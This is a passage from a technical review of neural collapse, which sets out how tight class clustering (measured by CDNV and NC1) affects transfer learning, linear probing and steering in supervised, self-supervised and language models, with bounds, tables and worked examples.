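The proof treats both training classes and new classes as random draws from the same large pool, the way statistics usually treats single examples. If the CDNV is low for many training classes, it should therefore be low on average for new ones. The bound on the CDNV of two new classes is the average over the training classes plus terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes. The bound holds only if the network keeps the means of all classes in the pool, including classes it has never seen, at least a minimum distance apart.

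A low CDNV on the new classes then guarantees few-shot accuracy. For k new classes with n examples each, picking the nearest estimated class mean has an expected error of at most

16(k − 1)(1 + 1/n) × CDNV

With five classes and five examples of each, the bound on the error is about 77 times the CDNV. Random guessing gives an error of 80%, so the bound is better than guessing only if the CDNV is below about 0.01. The bound is much tighter if the activations are normally distributed. Without such an assumption, it explains why collapse on the new classes would help but gives little information about how accurate a real network will be.

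Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze them and fitted linear classifiers to five new classes at a time. The new classes also clustered, though usually much less than the training classes. Networks trained on more classes clustered the new classes more tightly and classified them more accurately. But they clustered their training classes less tightly, since telling 60 classes apart is harder than telling 5 apart. As in the experiments with different losses, the networks that transferred better had looser clusters of their training classes.

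*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* also links collapse to better transfer, but it measures collapse on the new task. It reports that linear probes were more accurate on frozen networks with a lower NC1 on the new data. This held across public ImageNet networks, across the layers of a single network, and across datasets for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

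We would expect such a correlation almost by definition, since a low NC1 on the new data means the new classes are already well separated. The measure could still be useful for choosing which layer to probe, since it needs no separate test set. But we can't use it to determine whether clustering the training classes more tightly would have helped. The correlation was also weaker when the researchers measured NC1 and accuracy on the same new dataset than when they used NC1 on CIFAR-10 to predict accuracy on other datasets, which is odd if collapse on the new task is what matters.

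In the same study, networks with less collapse on the original training data (a higher NC1) transferred better, up to a point. In one experiment, the benefit ended at an NC1 of about 1.0, while in another it continued beyond 2.0. There has to be a limit, because an untrained network has a high NC1 and its activations transfer poorly. NC1 rises both when a network keeps more detail within each class and when it fails to separate the classes, and only the first is useful.

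Collapse on the new task is not always good either. The study fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify pet breeds. Training all layers gave an NC1 of 0.12 on the training images and 86.3% accuracy on new ones. Training only one block, with a shortcut from it to the classifier, gave weaker collapse (an NC1 of 0.39) but 92.1% accuracy. There were few images per breed, so the network with all layers trained probably collapsed its training examples partly by memorising them.

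### How far the two sides can be reconciled

Specifying which labels the clusters follow resolves much of the dispute. Tight clusters around the training labels should improve transfer to new labels that resemble them, and worsen transfer to labels that cut across the training classes or divide them more finely. Collapse measured on the new labels should correlate with better transfer, whatever the training labels were.

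The best test of the first claim uses the original labels. Kornblith and colleagues discarded each ImageNet network's classifier and trained a new one for the same thousand classes on 40,000 images that the network had not seen. Softmax did worst, and the losses with greater class separation did substantially better. This ranking was nearly the opposite of the one found when the new classifiers were trained on new labels.

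Pets are an intermediate case, because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Clustering slightly tighter than softmax's helped a little on pets, but the tightest clustering still did harm. Cosine softmax raised the error on pets only from 8.0% to 8.9%, but on flowers it raised the error from 6% to more than 24%. The car labels divide ImageNet's classes more finely. ImageNet has broad types such as "sports car" and "minivan", so a network can fit its training labels while treating different models of minivan as identical.

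The few-shot results fit this too, since Galanti and colleagues assume that new classes come from the same pool as the old ones. They tested two datasets made from the same CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-FS divides the classes between training and testing at random, so a new class often has close relatives among the training classes. FC-100 keeps whole groups of related classes on one side of the split. With five examples per class, accuracy was about 81% on CIFAR-FS and 57% on FC-100. But part of this gap arises because the new classes in FC-100 come from only a few groups, so they resemble each other more and are harder to tell apart.

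Some findings remain hard to reconcile. Kornblith and colleagues cite one few-shot study in which a penalty that increased class separation improved accuracy, and another in which switching to cosine softmax reduced separation and also improved accuracy. The vision transformer transferred equally well after its clusters loosened, so clustering is sometimes not what limits transfer. Hui and colleagues found that more collapsed networks made worse starting points even when all layers could adapt, whereas Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning erased most of the differences between losses. Hui and colleagues' networks had trained on only two broad classes for a very long time, which may have affected the early layers as well.

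*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* makes the reconciliation more precise with a bound on few-shot error whose leading term depends on the directional CDNV of the new classes, not on their total spread. This also explains why a single number for overall collapse can be misleading, as it was for the encoder trained with squared error.

### From transfer accuracy to concepts and steering

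Transfer accuracy is only a rough measure of interpretability. A probe that identifies car models can combine hundreds of small cues that nobody could name, so its accuracy does not show that the network has a clean direction for "red" or "has a roof rack". The experiments on losses, encoders and few-shot learning tested what a classifier can read from frozen activations, without adding steering vectors and observing the output. They are evidence about how clustering affects probes, but only indirect evidence about how probes relate to steering.

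*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* uses synthetic images that vary independently in four easily named properties: colour, background, shape and size. As self-supervised training went on, the difference-of-means directions for these properties became almost perpendicular to one another. That should help with steering, since moving a representation along one direction would hardly change its position along the others. But the experiment followed ordinary training without varying the clustering separately, and it did not test steering.

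A direct test would be to train networks with cosine softmax at several temperatures, then probe and steer the same concepts in each. Early layers are similar across networks, which suggests that steering vectors from the first two-thirds of the network would barely depend on temperature, though the later layers might respond to them differently. We can estimate the effect at the last layer with a small calculation.

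In a simple example, two equally common training classes have means 10 units apart, and half the photographs in each class show snow. Snow shifts the activation by 2 units at right angles to the line between the class means, and nothing else varies. Each activation is 5 units left or right of the centre, depending on its class, and 1 unit up or down, depending on snow. The CDNV of the training classes is 0.01, which means they are very tightly clustered, but a probe can still detect snow with perfect accuracy.

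The steering vector is less reliable. If one estimates it from ten random photographs with snow and ten without, the two sets will usually contain different proportions of each class. This adds a typical error of 2.2 units along the line between the classes, more than the 2 units that snow contributes. Steering towards snow would then often push an image at least as far towards one of the classes as towards snow. If the classes were less tightly clustered and snow shifted the activations by 10 units, the same error would hardly matter.

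The same limit applies to any concept that is independent of two such classes and present in half the examples. The concept's shift is part of the spread within each class, so if the class means are D apart and the CDNV is V, the shift can be at most 2√V × D. Tight clustering around the training labels therefore makes the steering vectors of unrelated concepts short compared with the distance between classes, even where probes still work perfectly. In the snow example, taking equal numbers of photographs from each class on both sides of the comparison removes the error, but this requires knowing which classes the network has clustered.

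## Models trained without labels

Self-supervised training uses unlabelled images and doesn't directly reward tight clusters or separable classes, whereas training on labels rewards both. If the classes become separable anyway, we can check how much clustering that required.

### What takes the place of the label

Many self-supervised methods start by making two altered copies of each picture, called views, typically using random crops, flips, blurring and changes of colour. They then train the network to produce similar activations for both views. On its own, this training would allow representation collapse.

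SimCLR, a contrastive method, prevents this by pushing other pictures away. For a view with activation z and a partner with activation z′, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z, z_j)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two activations, τ is a temperature, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner. The loss is small when z is much closer to its partner than to any other view. VICReg instead penalizes dimensions that vary too little, and it also penalizes correlations between dimensions so that they don't all repeat the same information.

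In effect, every picture becomes its own class, with its altered copies as members. Whatever the alterations leave unchanged takes the place of the label. Most random crops of a dog still show a dog, so a network can match two crops by the presence of a dog but not by its position in the frame. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) points out that random colour changes, without further precautions, would force a network to ignore colour completely, which harms any later task that depends on colour.

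*DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large self-supervised vision model, describes such features as "not biased toward any specific supervision or task". This is a fair description with respect to labels, but the choice of alterations introduces its own bias.

### Clustering by class in VICReg networks

In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly networks trained without labels cluster images by class. They mainly trained residual networks with VICReg for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They ran similar experiments with SimCLR, and on CIFAR-10 and photographs of food.

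Matching each altered training copy to the nearest mean identified its source picture almost every time. The same rule identified the real class of about 41% of training images, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. A network trained on the labels reached 100%. But on new images, the self-supervised network did slightly better than a supervised one trained without altered copies, so much of the supervised network's perfect clustering was probably memorisation. Adding altered copies to the supervised network's training considerably improved its result on new images.

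Altered copies of the same picture clustered early in training, while clustering by class kept improving until the end. Later in training, the copies hardly moved closer together, and most of the improvement in the loss came from the terms that spread activations out. When Ben-Shaul and colleagues cut the weight of the variance term from 25 to 5, probes for the classes became much less accurate. Raising the weight to 100 made little difference to the probes' accuracy, even though the copies then matched less closely.

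Spreading activations out could make any grouping of the images easier to read, including meaningless ones. To test this, the researchers labelled the images with a second network's predictions from different stages of its supervised training. These labels start out arbitrary and end up close to the real classes. As self-supervised training of the first network went on, probes for labels close to the real classes improved, while probes for arbitrary labels barely did. The CDNV of the real classes also fell relative to that of the arbitrary ones, but only because the means of the real classes moved farther apart. Relative variance within classes stayed about the same, whereas in neural collapse it shrinks towards zero.

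Probe accuracy generally rose with depth, but accuracy on the 100 classes peaked before the last layers. The 20 broad groups gained relatively more from the deeper layers. The best layer for a fine distinction, such as sharks versus rays, may therefore come a few layers before the best layer for a broad group such as "fish".

Taş and Wagner cite this study to justify using probe accuracy as a measure of neural collapse, arguing that it agrees with the accuracy of picking the nearest class mean. The agreement was loose, since picking the nearest mean was only about three quarters as accurate as the probe for the real classes. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show collapse, because both methods can succeed on widely scattered activations. The high probe accuracy of one of their own traffic forecasters is evidence of separability but not of collapse, since its CDNV was 0.95 on one dataset and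 2.46 on another.

### Why classes emerge, and in which directions

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* offers a partial explanation for contrastive methods. Pushing all other pictures away also pushes cats away from other cats, which should work against a cat cluster. But with 100 equally common classes, only about 1% of the pictures pushed away from a cat are cats. The study compares the ordinary loss with one that uses labels for a single purpose, to leave pictures of the same class out of the set pushed away. With C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

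log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

This is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand. If training could set the activations freely, the version with labels would be lowest when each class collapses to a single point and these points form a simplex ETF.

However, the bound can't explain why the clusters follow real classes, because it holds just as well for a random division of the images into C equal groups. A network can't collapse to all of these groupings at once, so something other than the loss must make it cluster by real class. The most likely causes are the alterations, which can make one cat look more like another, and the tendency of networks to give similar images similar activations.

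A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in activations. With 100 labelled examples per class, probes reached 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the network was trained with the ordinary loss and 73.7% when it was trained with the version that uses labels. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 86.3% and 95.6%.

Self-supervised training reduces variance mostly in the directions that separate classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* tracked SimCLR, VICReg, DINOv2 and MAE over 1,000 epochs of training on a subset of ImageNet. DINOv2 trains one network to match another's output, and MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. For two classes with normally distributed noise, this drop in the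 directional CDNV would cut the classification error of a boundary halfway between the class means from 24–36% to roughly 0.2–8%.

The study also proves that two independent concepts with low directional CDNVs must have nearly perpendicular difference-of-means directions. Suppose shape and colour are independent, but their directions overlap. Changing the colour then also moves an activation along the shape direction, which adds to the variance within each shape. If each concept has two equally common values and the two difference vectors are equally long, the cosine of the angle between them is at most 2√V, where V is the directional CDNV. The angle is therefore at least 69 degrees at V = 1/32, but is only guaranteed to be at least 45 degrees at V = 1/8.

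Loose clusters also let other concepts shift activations further. When the ordinary CDNV of two classes is 0.01, an independent concept can shift activations by at most a fifth of the distance between the class means. When the CDNV is 1, the limit is twice that distance, so the concept's steering vector can be large compared with the error in estimating it.

### Class collapse in contrastive training with labels

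The supervised contrastive loss has the same form as the contrastive loss, but it pulls an image towards all images with the same label, not only towards another view of itself. This makes it useful for testing how labels affect distinctions they don't record.

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on broad labels, then fitted linear probes to predict finer ones. The last column of the table gives the highest accuracy a probe could reach if every broad class had collapsed to one point and the fine classes were equally common.

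| Images | Broad labels | Fine labels | Supervised contrastive | Unsupervised contrastive | Limit under full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 51.8% | 77.6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 56.1% | 60.5% | 20% |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 95.4% | 98.4% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 43.9% | 44.9% | 33.5% |

Fine labels were harder to read after supervised contrastive training, but all the results are far above the limit, so none of these networks had fully collapsed on new images. Chen and colleagues attribute the large gap on CIFAR-10 to the dataset having only two broad labels, which makes collapse easier. The number of labels can't fully explain the gap, since MNIST also had two and lost only three points. The researchers trained all the contrastive losses alongside a classifier for the broad labels, so even the "unsupervised" column involves some supervision, and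 the comparison may understate the effect of labels.

They also proved that a network that has collapsed on its training data will fail at fine labels as the amount of data grows. The theorem depends on a strict definition of failure. To succeed, a probe that uses the mean activation of each subclass as its weights must give the right subclass at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, for a fixed γ above 1. Such a probe can't magnify small differences, so subclasses can count as lost even when the difference between them has shrunk but not vanished.

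Preventing collapse is not enough to preserve subclasses, because the images in a class can spread out arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues derived a bound on the probe's error that depends on how tightly each subclass clusters relative to the spread of the whole class. In their experiments, adding a loss that spreads each class out worked well only with altered copies of the images, and accuracy on fine labels dropped by 35 percentage points without them. Adding both this loss and a network that reconstructs the images raised accuracy by an average of 11 points over the supervised contrastive loss.

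In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied whether the supervised loss by itself forces classes to collapse on new inputs. They analysed a linear model on artificial data, where each input combines a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. Every optimal solution collapses the classes on the training data. But if the number of input dimensions is far larger than the square of the number of training examples (including altered copies), some optimal solutions still allow a linear classifier to identify the subclass of new inputs almost perfectly. In the optimal solution with the smallest weights, no linear classifier can identify the subclass better than chance if the subclass feature averages zero.

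The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network keeps subclasses distinct. Xue and colleagues suspect that gradient descent favours simple solutions and so discards subclasses, though they did not prove this. In their experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100 first got better at separating the 100 fine classes, then began to get worse after about 200 epochs. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in small language models.

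The final accuracy on the fine classes was 26%, close to the 20% limit under full collapse. Chen and colleagues got 56% with the same images and broad labels, so the amount of collapse depends heavily on training details. Mixing in some of the unsupervised loss raised the accuracy from 26% to 41%. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives the variance within classes at the optimum and recommends training settings that keep it above zero.

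### Feature suppression in training without labels

Removing labels brings a different risk, called feature suppression. An unsupervised contrastive network has to tell pictures apart, and it may do so with features that have nothing to do with what people care about. Xue and colleagues identified two conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights loses the class feature entirely:

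- The output has too few dimensions for all the features, and the class feature varies less than the ones that fit.
- There are so many irrelevant features that nearly every picture has its own, and the alterations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. Extra output dimensions don't help in this case.

One test of the first condition added random bits to CIFAR-10 images. The bits make the images easier to tell apart but are unrelated to their content. Probes for the ten classes reached only 34% accuracy in the narrowest network and 77% in one 32 times as wide. Wider networks usually perform better, so some of this gain may have nothing to do with suppression.

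In the experiment with random bits on CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training gave 61% accuracy on the broad labels and 28% on the fine ones, while unsupervised training gave 52% and 34%. Training without labels therefore preserves more of what distinguishes individual pictures but less information about the broad classes, and what it preserves may not include the concept someone wants to probe.

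### Why the projection head is thrown away

Self-supervised methods usually add a small network, the projection head, on top of the main network (the backbone) and apply the loss to the head's output. After training, researchers discard the head and keep the backbone.

In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues trained probes to predict ImageNet classes from each layer of a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head. For self-supervised methods, the probes were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate at the end of the backbone than at the end of the head. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy was highest at the last layer of the head.

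The projection head removes information that the loss trains the network to ignore. Without the head, the backbone would have to do this. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) supports this with theory. In linear models, contrastive training makes feature strengths more unequal with each layer. In non-linear networks, lower layers can learn features that are absent from higher ones.

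Bordes and colleagues then tested whether the cause is a mismatch between the training task and the probed concept. They kept the SimCLR loss but paired different images from the same ImageNet class instead of two views of one image. Probes for the ImageNet classes then worked better at the end of the head than at the end of the backbone. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbours, chosen using another self-supervised model, reduced the backbone's advantage over the head without using labels.

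Another experiment used rendered images of three-dimensional objects, varying the object's rotation, the colour of the floor, and the colour and position of a light. In a network trained to predict rotation, probes for rotation worked best at the last layer, while probes for the other properties worked best three to five layers earlier. In a SimCLR network, probes for all the properties worked best before the projection head, though not all at the same layer.

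The best layer to probe in a self-supervised model is therefore likely to depend on the concept, so it makes sense to try several. For satellite images and scenes of simple geometric objects, probes on a SimCLR network did best at the first layer of the head rather than at the end of the backbone.

Measurements at the end of the head, where the loss is applied, can also be misleading. When Bordes and colleagues varied training settings such as the temperature and learning rate, probe accuracy changed a great deal there but stayed almost stable at the end of the backbone. How tightly classes cluster in the head may therefore have little bearing on the backbone layers that people use.

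### Supervised and self-supervised models compared

Labels seem to help most with concepts closely related to the labels themselves. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a vision transformer of the same architecture trained on the thousand ImageNet labels. For 12 broad categories, such as cats, birds and furniture, the study looked for single activation coordinates that rank a random image from the category above a random other image more than 70% of the time. It found at least one for 11 categories in the supervised model and for nine in DINOv2. An animal detector that combined 50 coordinates ranked pairs correctly 98% of the time in the supervised model and 83% in DINOv2.

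These categories are groups of ImageNet classes, so they favour the supervised model. Checking coordinates one at a time can also miss concepts that lie along other directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found such directions in DINOv2 with sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Of about 490,000 features, 479 matched a broad category almost perfectly. Six of an equal number of random vectors did, and none of DINOv2's roughly 61,000 original coordinates did.

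Self-supervised models often do better on concepts that the labels leave out, but not always. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. ImageNet labels name the main object but don't mark its outline. The probe was right 86.7% of the time on a small DINOv2 model and 84.2% on a large supervised one, against a baseline of about 72.6%. MAE, which is also trained without labels, did poorly, so removing labels is not enough to make this concept readable.

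A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) raises this concern about the same probe and repeats its main measurements with three kinds of probe to see which results hold for all of them.

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used linear probes to predict attributes that people associate with objects. The self-supervised Swin-V2 did better than Max ViT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, and models trained on both images and text did best. This suggests that training on labels hurts probe performance, but the two vision models also differ in architecture, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from an experiment that changed only the labels.

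### Another source of separability

Self-supervised networks can separate classes well while keeping a high class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), so neural collapse is not the general source of separability. Their variance is low along the directions between class means, but this is close to a restatement of separability, so it doesn't explain much.

A better explanation is that training determines which differences between images a network has to keep and which it can ignore. In the experiment with different SimCLR pairs, changing the pairs changed which concepts were readable at the end of the head, even though the loss kept the same form. Labels and alterations are two ways to choose the pairs. On this explanation, clustering is mostly a by-product of removing differences that don't matter for the training task.

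Low variance along the difference of means is still useful, because the same direction can then be used for both reading and steering. Separability alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise and identifies the concept perfectly. But the difference of means lies along the first coordinate, and a probe using only that coordinate would be wrong about 46% of the time.

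The comparisons of supervised and self-supervised models measured how well concepts can be read or detected, so the effect on steering is still unknown. A self-supervised backbone has no class scores to steer, so researchers must first attach a classifier or another model. If the classifier is linear and sits directly on the steered layer, its weights fully determine how the scores change. Steering an earlier layer would be more informative because it would show whether the later layers, which learned without labels, pass the change on.

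## Measurements in language models

A language model that predicts text is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, called the context, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Its last stage scores each token as an image classifier scores each class, so researchers can look for neural collapse in the same way.

However, classes defined by the next token need not match human concepts. "The capital of France is" and "She took the night train to" can both continue with "Paris", which puts them in the same class although they have little else in common. Angry and calm sentences also share many next tokens, so even perfect clustering by next token would not guarantee that a probe could detect anger.

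### Why language models can't fully collapse

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears, and language modelling meets none of them. Their examples come from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The language models in the study have too many classes for the class means to form a simplex ETF, which needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. TinyStories contains 29,233 different tokens, while the widest model has 1,024 dimensions. The classes are also very uneven, with an average of 16,000 examples per token and a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Most language models pass over their data only a few times, so they never reach the terminal phase in which collapse occurs.

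Text does not meet the remaining condition, that the same input always has the same label. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories start with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of these continue with a comma. A model gives identical contexts identical activations, so the same point belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of other tokens. If each of these classes collapsed to its mean, the means would coincide, and the model could not distinguish the tokens in any other context. More dimensions or longer training would not change this.

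### Collapse measures in 230 small models

Wu and Papyan tested whether language models move towards collapse even if they don't reach it. They trained 230 transformers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories for up to ten passes through the data. Larger and longer-trained models had less variance within each class, relative to the distances between class means. Their class means were also spread more evenly in all directions, and their predictions more often matched the class with the nearest mean. All three trends were associated with lower validation loss, which means better predictions on new text.

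Self-duality, the alignment of a token's weight vector with its class mean, lets one direction serve for both reading and steering. This alignment did not develop as model size increased, although the degree of misalignment became more uniform across tokens.

Larger models tend to improve on many measures at once, so these correlations don't show that collapse causes better predictions. As a stricter test, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of their training data.

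| Property | Share of variation in validation loss explained (R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance within classes | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread of class means | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Uniform alignment with the weights | 0.00 | 0.9784 |
| Agreement with the nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

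With seven tests, a cautious threshold for each p-value is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Self-duality, even spread and agreement with the nearest mean have p-values below it, but low variance within classes does not. The link between tight clusters and good predictions is therefore much weaker among models of the same size than across sizes.

Another problem with the measure of variance is that it depends on the scale of the activations. Wu and Papyan divided the CDNV by the squared distance between the class means a second time, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. If all activations become ten times as large, the ordinary CDNV stays the same, but this version falls by a factor of 100. Class means grew longer in wider and longer-trained models, so part of the apparent collapse may be growth in scale. The agreement with the nearest class mean doesn't have this problem,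 because rescaling the activations doesn't change which mean is nearest.

### How much variance is left in larger models

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, ran Wikipedia text through 14 publicly available models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and recorded each model's activations at the second-to-last layer. In the main analysis, Abrahao grouped contexts by next token, for about 500 common tokens, and then used k-means to sort the tokens' mean activations into ten broad categories. These categories only partly match parts of speech.

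The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

- within a token: how much contexts with the same next token differ from one another
- between tokens in a category: how far the tokens' means lie from their category's mean
- between categories: how far the category means lie from the overall mean

The table shows eight of the models. The CDNV is the standard version, measured between the ten categories.

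| Model | Within a token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories | CDNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.62 |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 9.41 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.05 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 9.91 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 3.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.29 |
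| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.08 |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79–91% of the variance was within a token and 4–12% was between categories. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, and they barely changed when Abrahao repeated the measurement on eight of the models with about 25,000 tokens instead of 500. The CDNV rose somewhat in the repeated measurement, to as much as 12.7.

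These models are far from collapse, but their categories can still be readable. GPT-2 Small's CDNV is about the same as in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example, where two classes were almost perfectly separable, although estimating the direction between them took many examples.

The large variance within tokens could help with probing. Contexts that share a next token vary in topic, tone and language, so some of the information about these is in the variance that full collapse would remove. But the size of the variance alone doesn't show how much of this information it carries.

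### A test for the simplex that almost any arrangement passes

A common test for a simplex ETF is to subtract the overall mean from K class means and check whether the average cosine between pairs is close to −1/(K − 1), the value for a simplex. Abrahao shows that passing this test is almost no evidence that the class means form one.

After the subtraction, the vectors v_1, …, v_K add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero, and multiplying it out gives

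Σ_k ‖v_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} ⟨v_j, v_k⟩ = 0

If K vectors sum to zero and all have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For example, the corners of a square centred on the origin are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The four neighbouring pairs have cosine 0 and the two opposite pairs have cosine −1. The average is −1/3, the same as for a simplex of four classes, even though the square's angles are unequal.

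An earlier version of Abrahao's paper made this mistake, treating an average cosine of −0.10 for ten categories as evidence of a simplex, which would give −0.111. Random groupings of the same tokens did as well or better. A valid test has to measure how much the cosines vary between pairs.

Wu and Papyan measured this variation as the standard deviation of the cosines divided by their average. This ratio rose with model size, whereas in a simplex it would be zero. But the average was shrinking towards zero, so the ratio could rise even if the angles became more equal. Their result therefore doesn't show whether larger models move towards a simplex or away from it.

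### A minimum spread within categories

Abrahao argues that the remaining variance is information about the context, which the model needs for its predictions, and not a sign of unfinished collapse. The theoretical support is a lower bound for a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let u be the difference between their weight vectors, with length at most R. Given that the next token is one of the two, the probability q of "he" depends on the context only through ⟨u, h⟩. If the context affects the choice, the activations therefore have to vary along u. The bound on their variance D is

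D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here q̄ is the average of q, and I is the information that the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next. The proof has three steps. First, a larger I requires q to vary more. Second, changing q requires a change in ⟨u, h⟩ at least four times as large. Third, the variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at most R² times the total variance of the activations.

Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and "she" has a probability of 0.9 in the other half. Then I is 0.37, and with R = 1 the bound requires a variance of at least 1.5. The actual minimum is 4.8, because ⟨u, h⟩ has to be 2.2 in one half and −2.2 in the other.

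The example also shows why uncertainty spreads out the activations of contexts that share a next token. One in ten contexts followed by "he" is one in which "she" was more likely, so the activations for "he" can't all be the same. Even if the activations vary in no other way, 36% of their variance is within a token.

But "forbidden" overstates the bound, which limits absolute variance, while neural collapse concerns variance relative to the distance between means. Two categories, each with a variance of 4.8, would have a CDNV of only 0.0005 if their means were 100 units apart. The bound also applies to categories, and the individual tokens within them could still collapse if context always determined the next token. For categories of more than two tokens, Abrahao only conjectures a similar bound, which would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of 500 tokens.

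The measurements give the idea more support. Abrahao compared the spread between token means in each category with the information that context provides about the choice of token, using four models and four ways of grouping tokens. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations. When the categories were parts of speech, the information measured in one model also predicted the spread in another, so the result is not just an artefact of computing both quantities from the same activations.

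However, neither the total variance in a category nor the variance within tokens showed this relationship. The law that Abrahao confirmed therefore concerns a component that makes up 4–13% of the variance. The other 79–91% plausibly also stores useful context, since an activation has to determine the probabilities of thousands of tokens, but these correlations don't establish that.

### Categories that form early, fade and partly return

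Abrahao also tracked category structure through training, using saved copies of six Pythia models. The share of variance between categories stayed at about 3% for the first 16 steps, then rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000 in most models. In four of the six, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, for example from 6.5% to 11.4% in Pythia-160M. It did not rise again in Pythia-1B, for unknown reasons.

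OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model from another family, gave similar results. The share was 20% after about one billion training tokens, 8% after 21 billion, 12% after 1.3 trillion and 11% after 4 trillion. OLMo-2 met three of the four criteria for a replication that Abrahao had set in advance. It narrowly missed the fourth, which required the CDNV between categories to be at least 1.3 times as high at the end as at its early minimum.

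In the synthetic languages of Zhao and colleagues, similarity by hidden factors also appeared early but then faded and did not recover. Abrahao suggests that real text may differ because categories stay useful for predicting it, but no experiment has tested this explanation. The models' predictions kept improving while their categories loosened, so looser categories are not a sign of a worse model.

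### Where the two studies conflict

The findings conflict most clearly on model size. Wu and Papyan found tighter clusters in larger models, while Abrahao found no consistent trend. Their different measures may explain much of this conflict. An earlier version of Abrahao's paper used the same modified CDNV as Wu and Papyan and reported that clustering improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. Abrahao now attributes a factor of 64 in that improvement to the larger number of dimensions alone, and finds a flat or slightly reversed trend with the standard CDNV.

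The studies also differ in what they measured. Wu and Papyan measured distances between individual tokens at the last layer, in models they had trained on simple stories for up to ten passes. Abrahao's CDNV compares ten broad categories at the second-to-last layer, in models trained on much more varied text. Token clusters could tighten while the broad categories stay loose. Calculating the standard CDNV for the 230 small models would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

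Wu and Papyan also interpret the remaining variance differently from Abrahao. They treat collapse as a state that language models approach with scale and suggest that training towards it might help. If Abrahao is right, pushing a language model towards collapse could remove information that it needs. Neither study tested this by training models with a penalty on variance. Abrahao's results don't cover instruction-tuned models or models above 6.9 billion parameters.

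### Contexts that share possible next tokens

Concepts can often be read from linear directions in a language model's activations despite the lack of collapse, so something else must produce those directions. One explanation is that related contexts can continue in similar ways, so a model can use similar activations for them. For example, many of the words that can follow "The vet examined the" can also follow "The farmer fed the".

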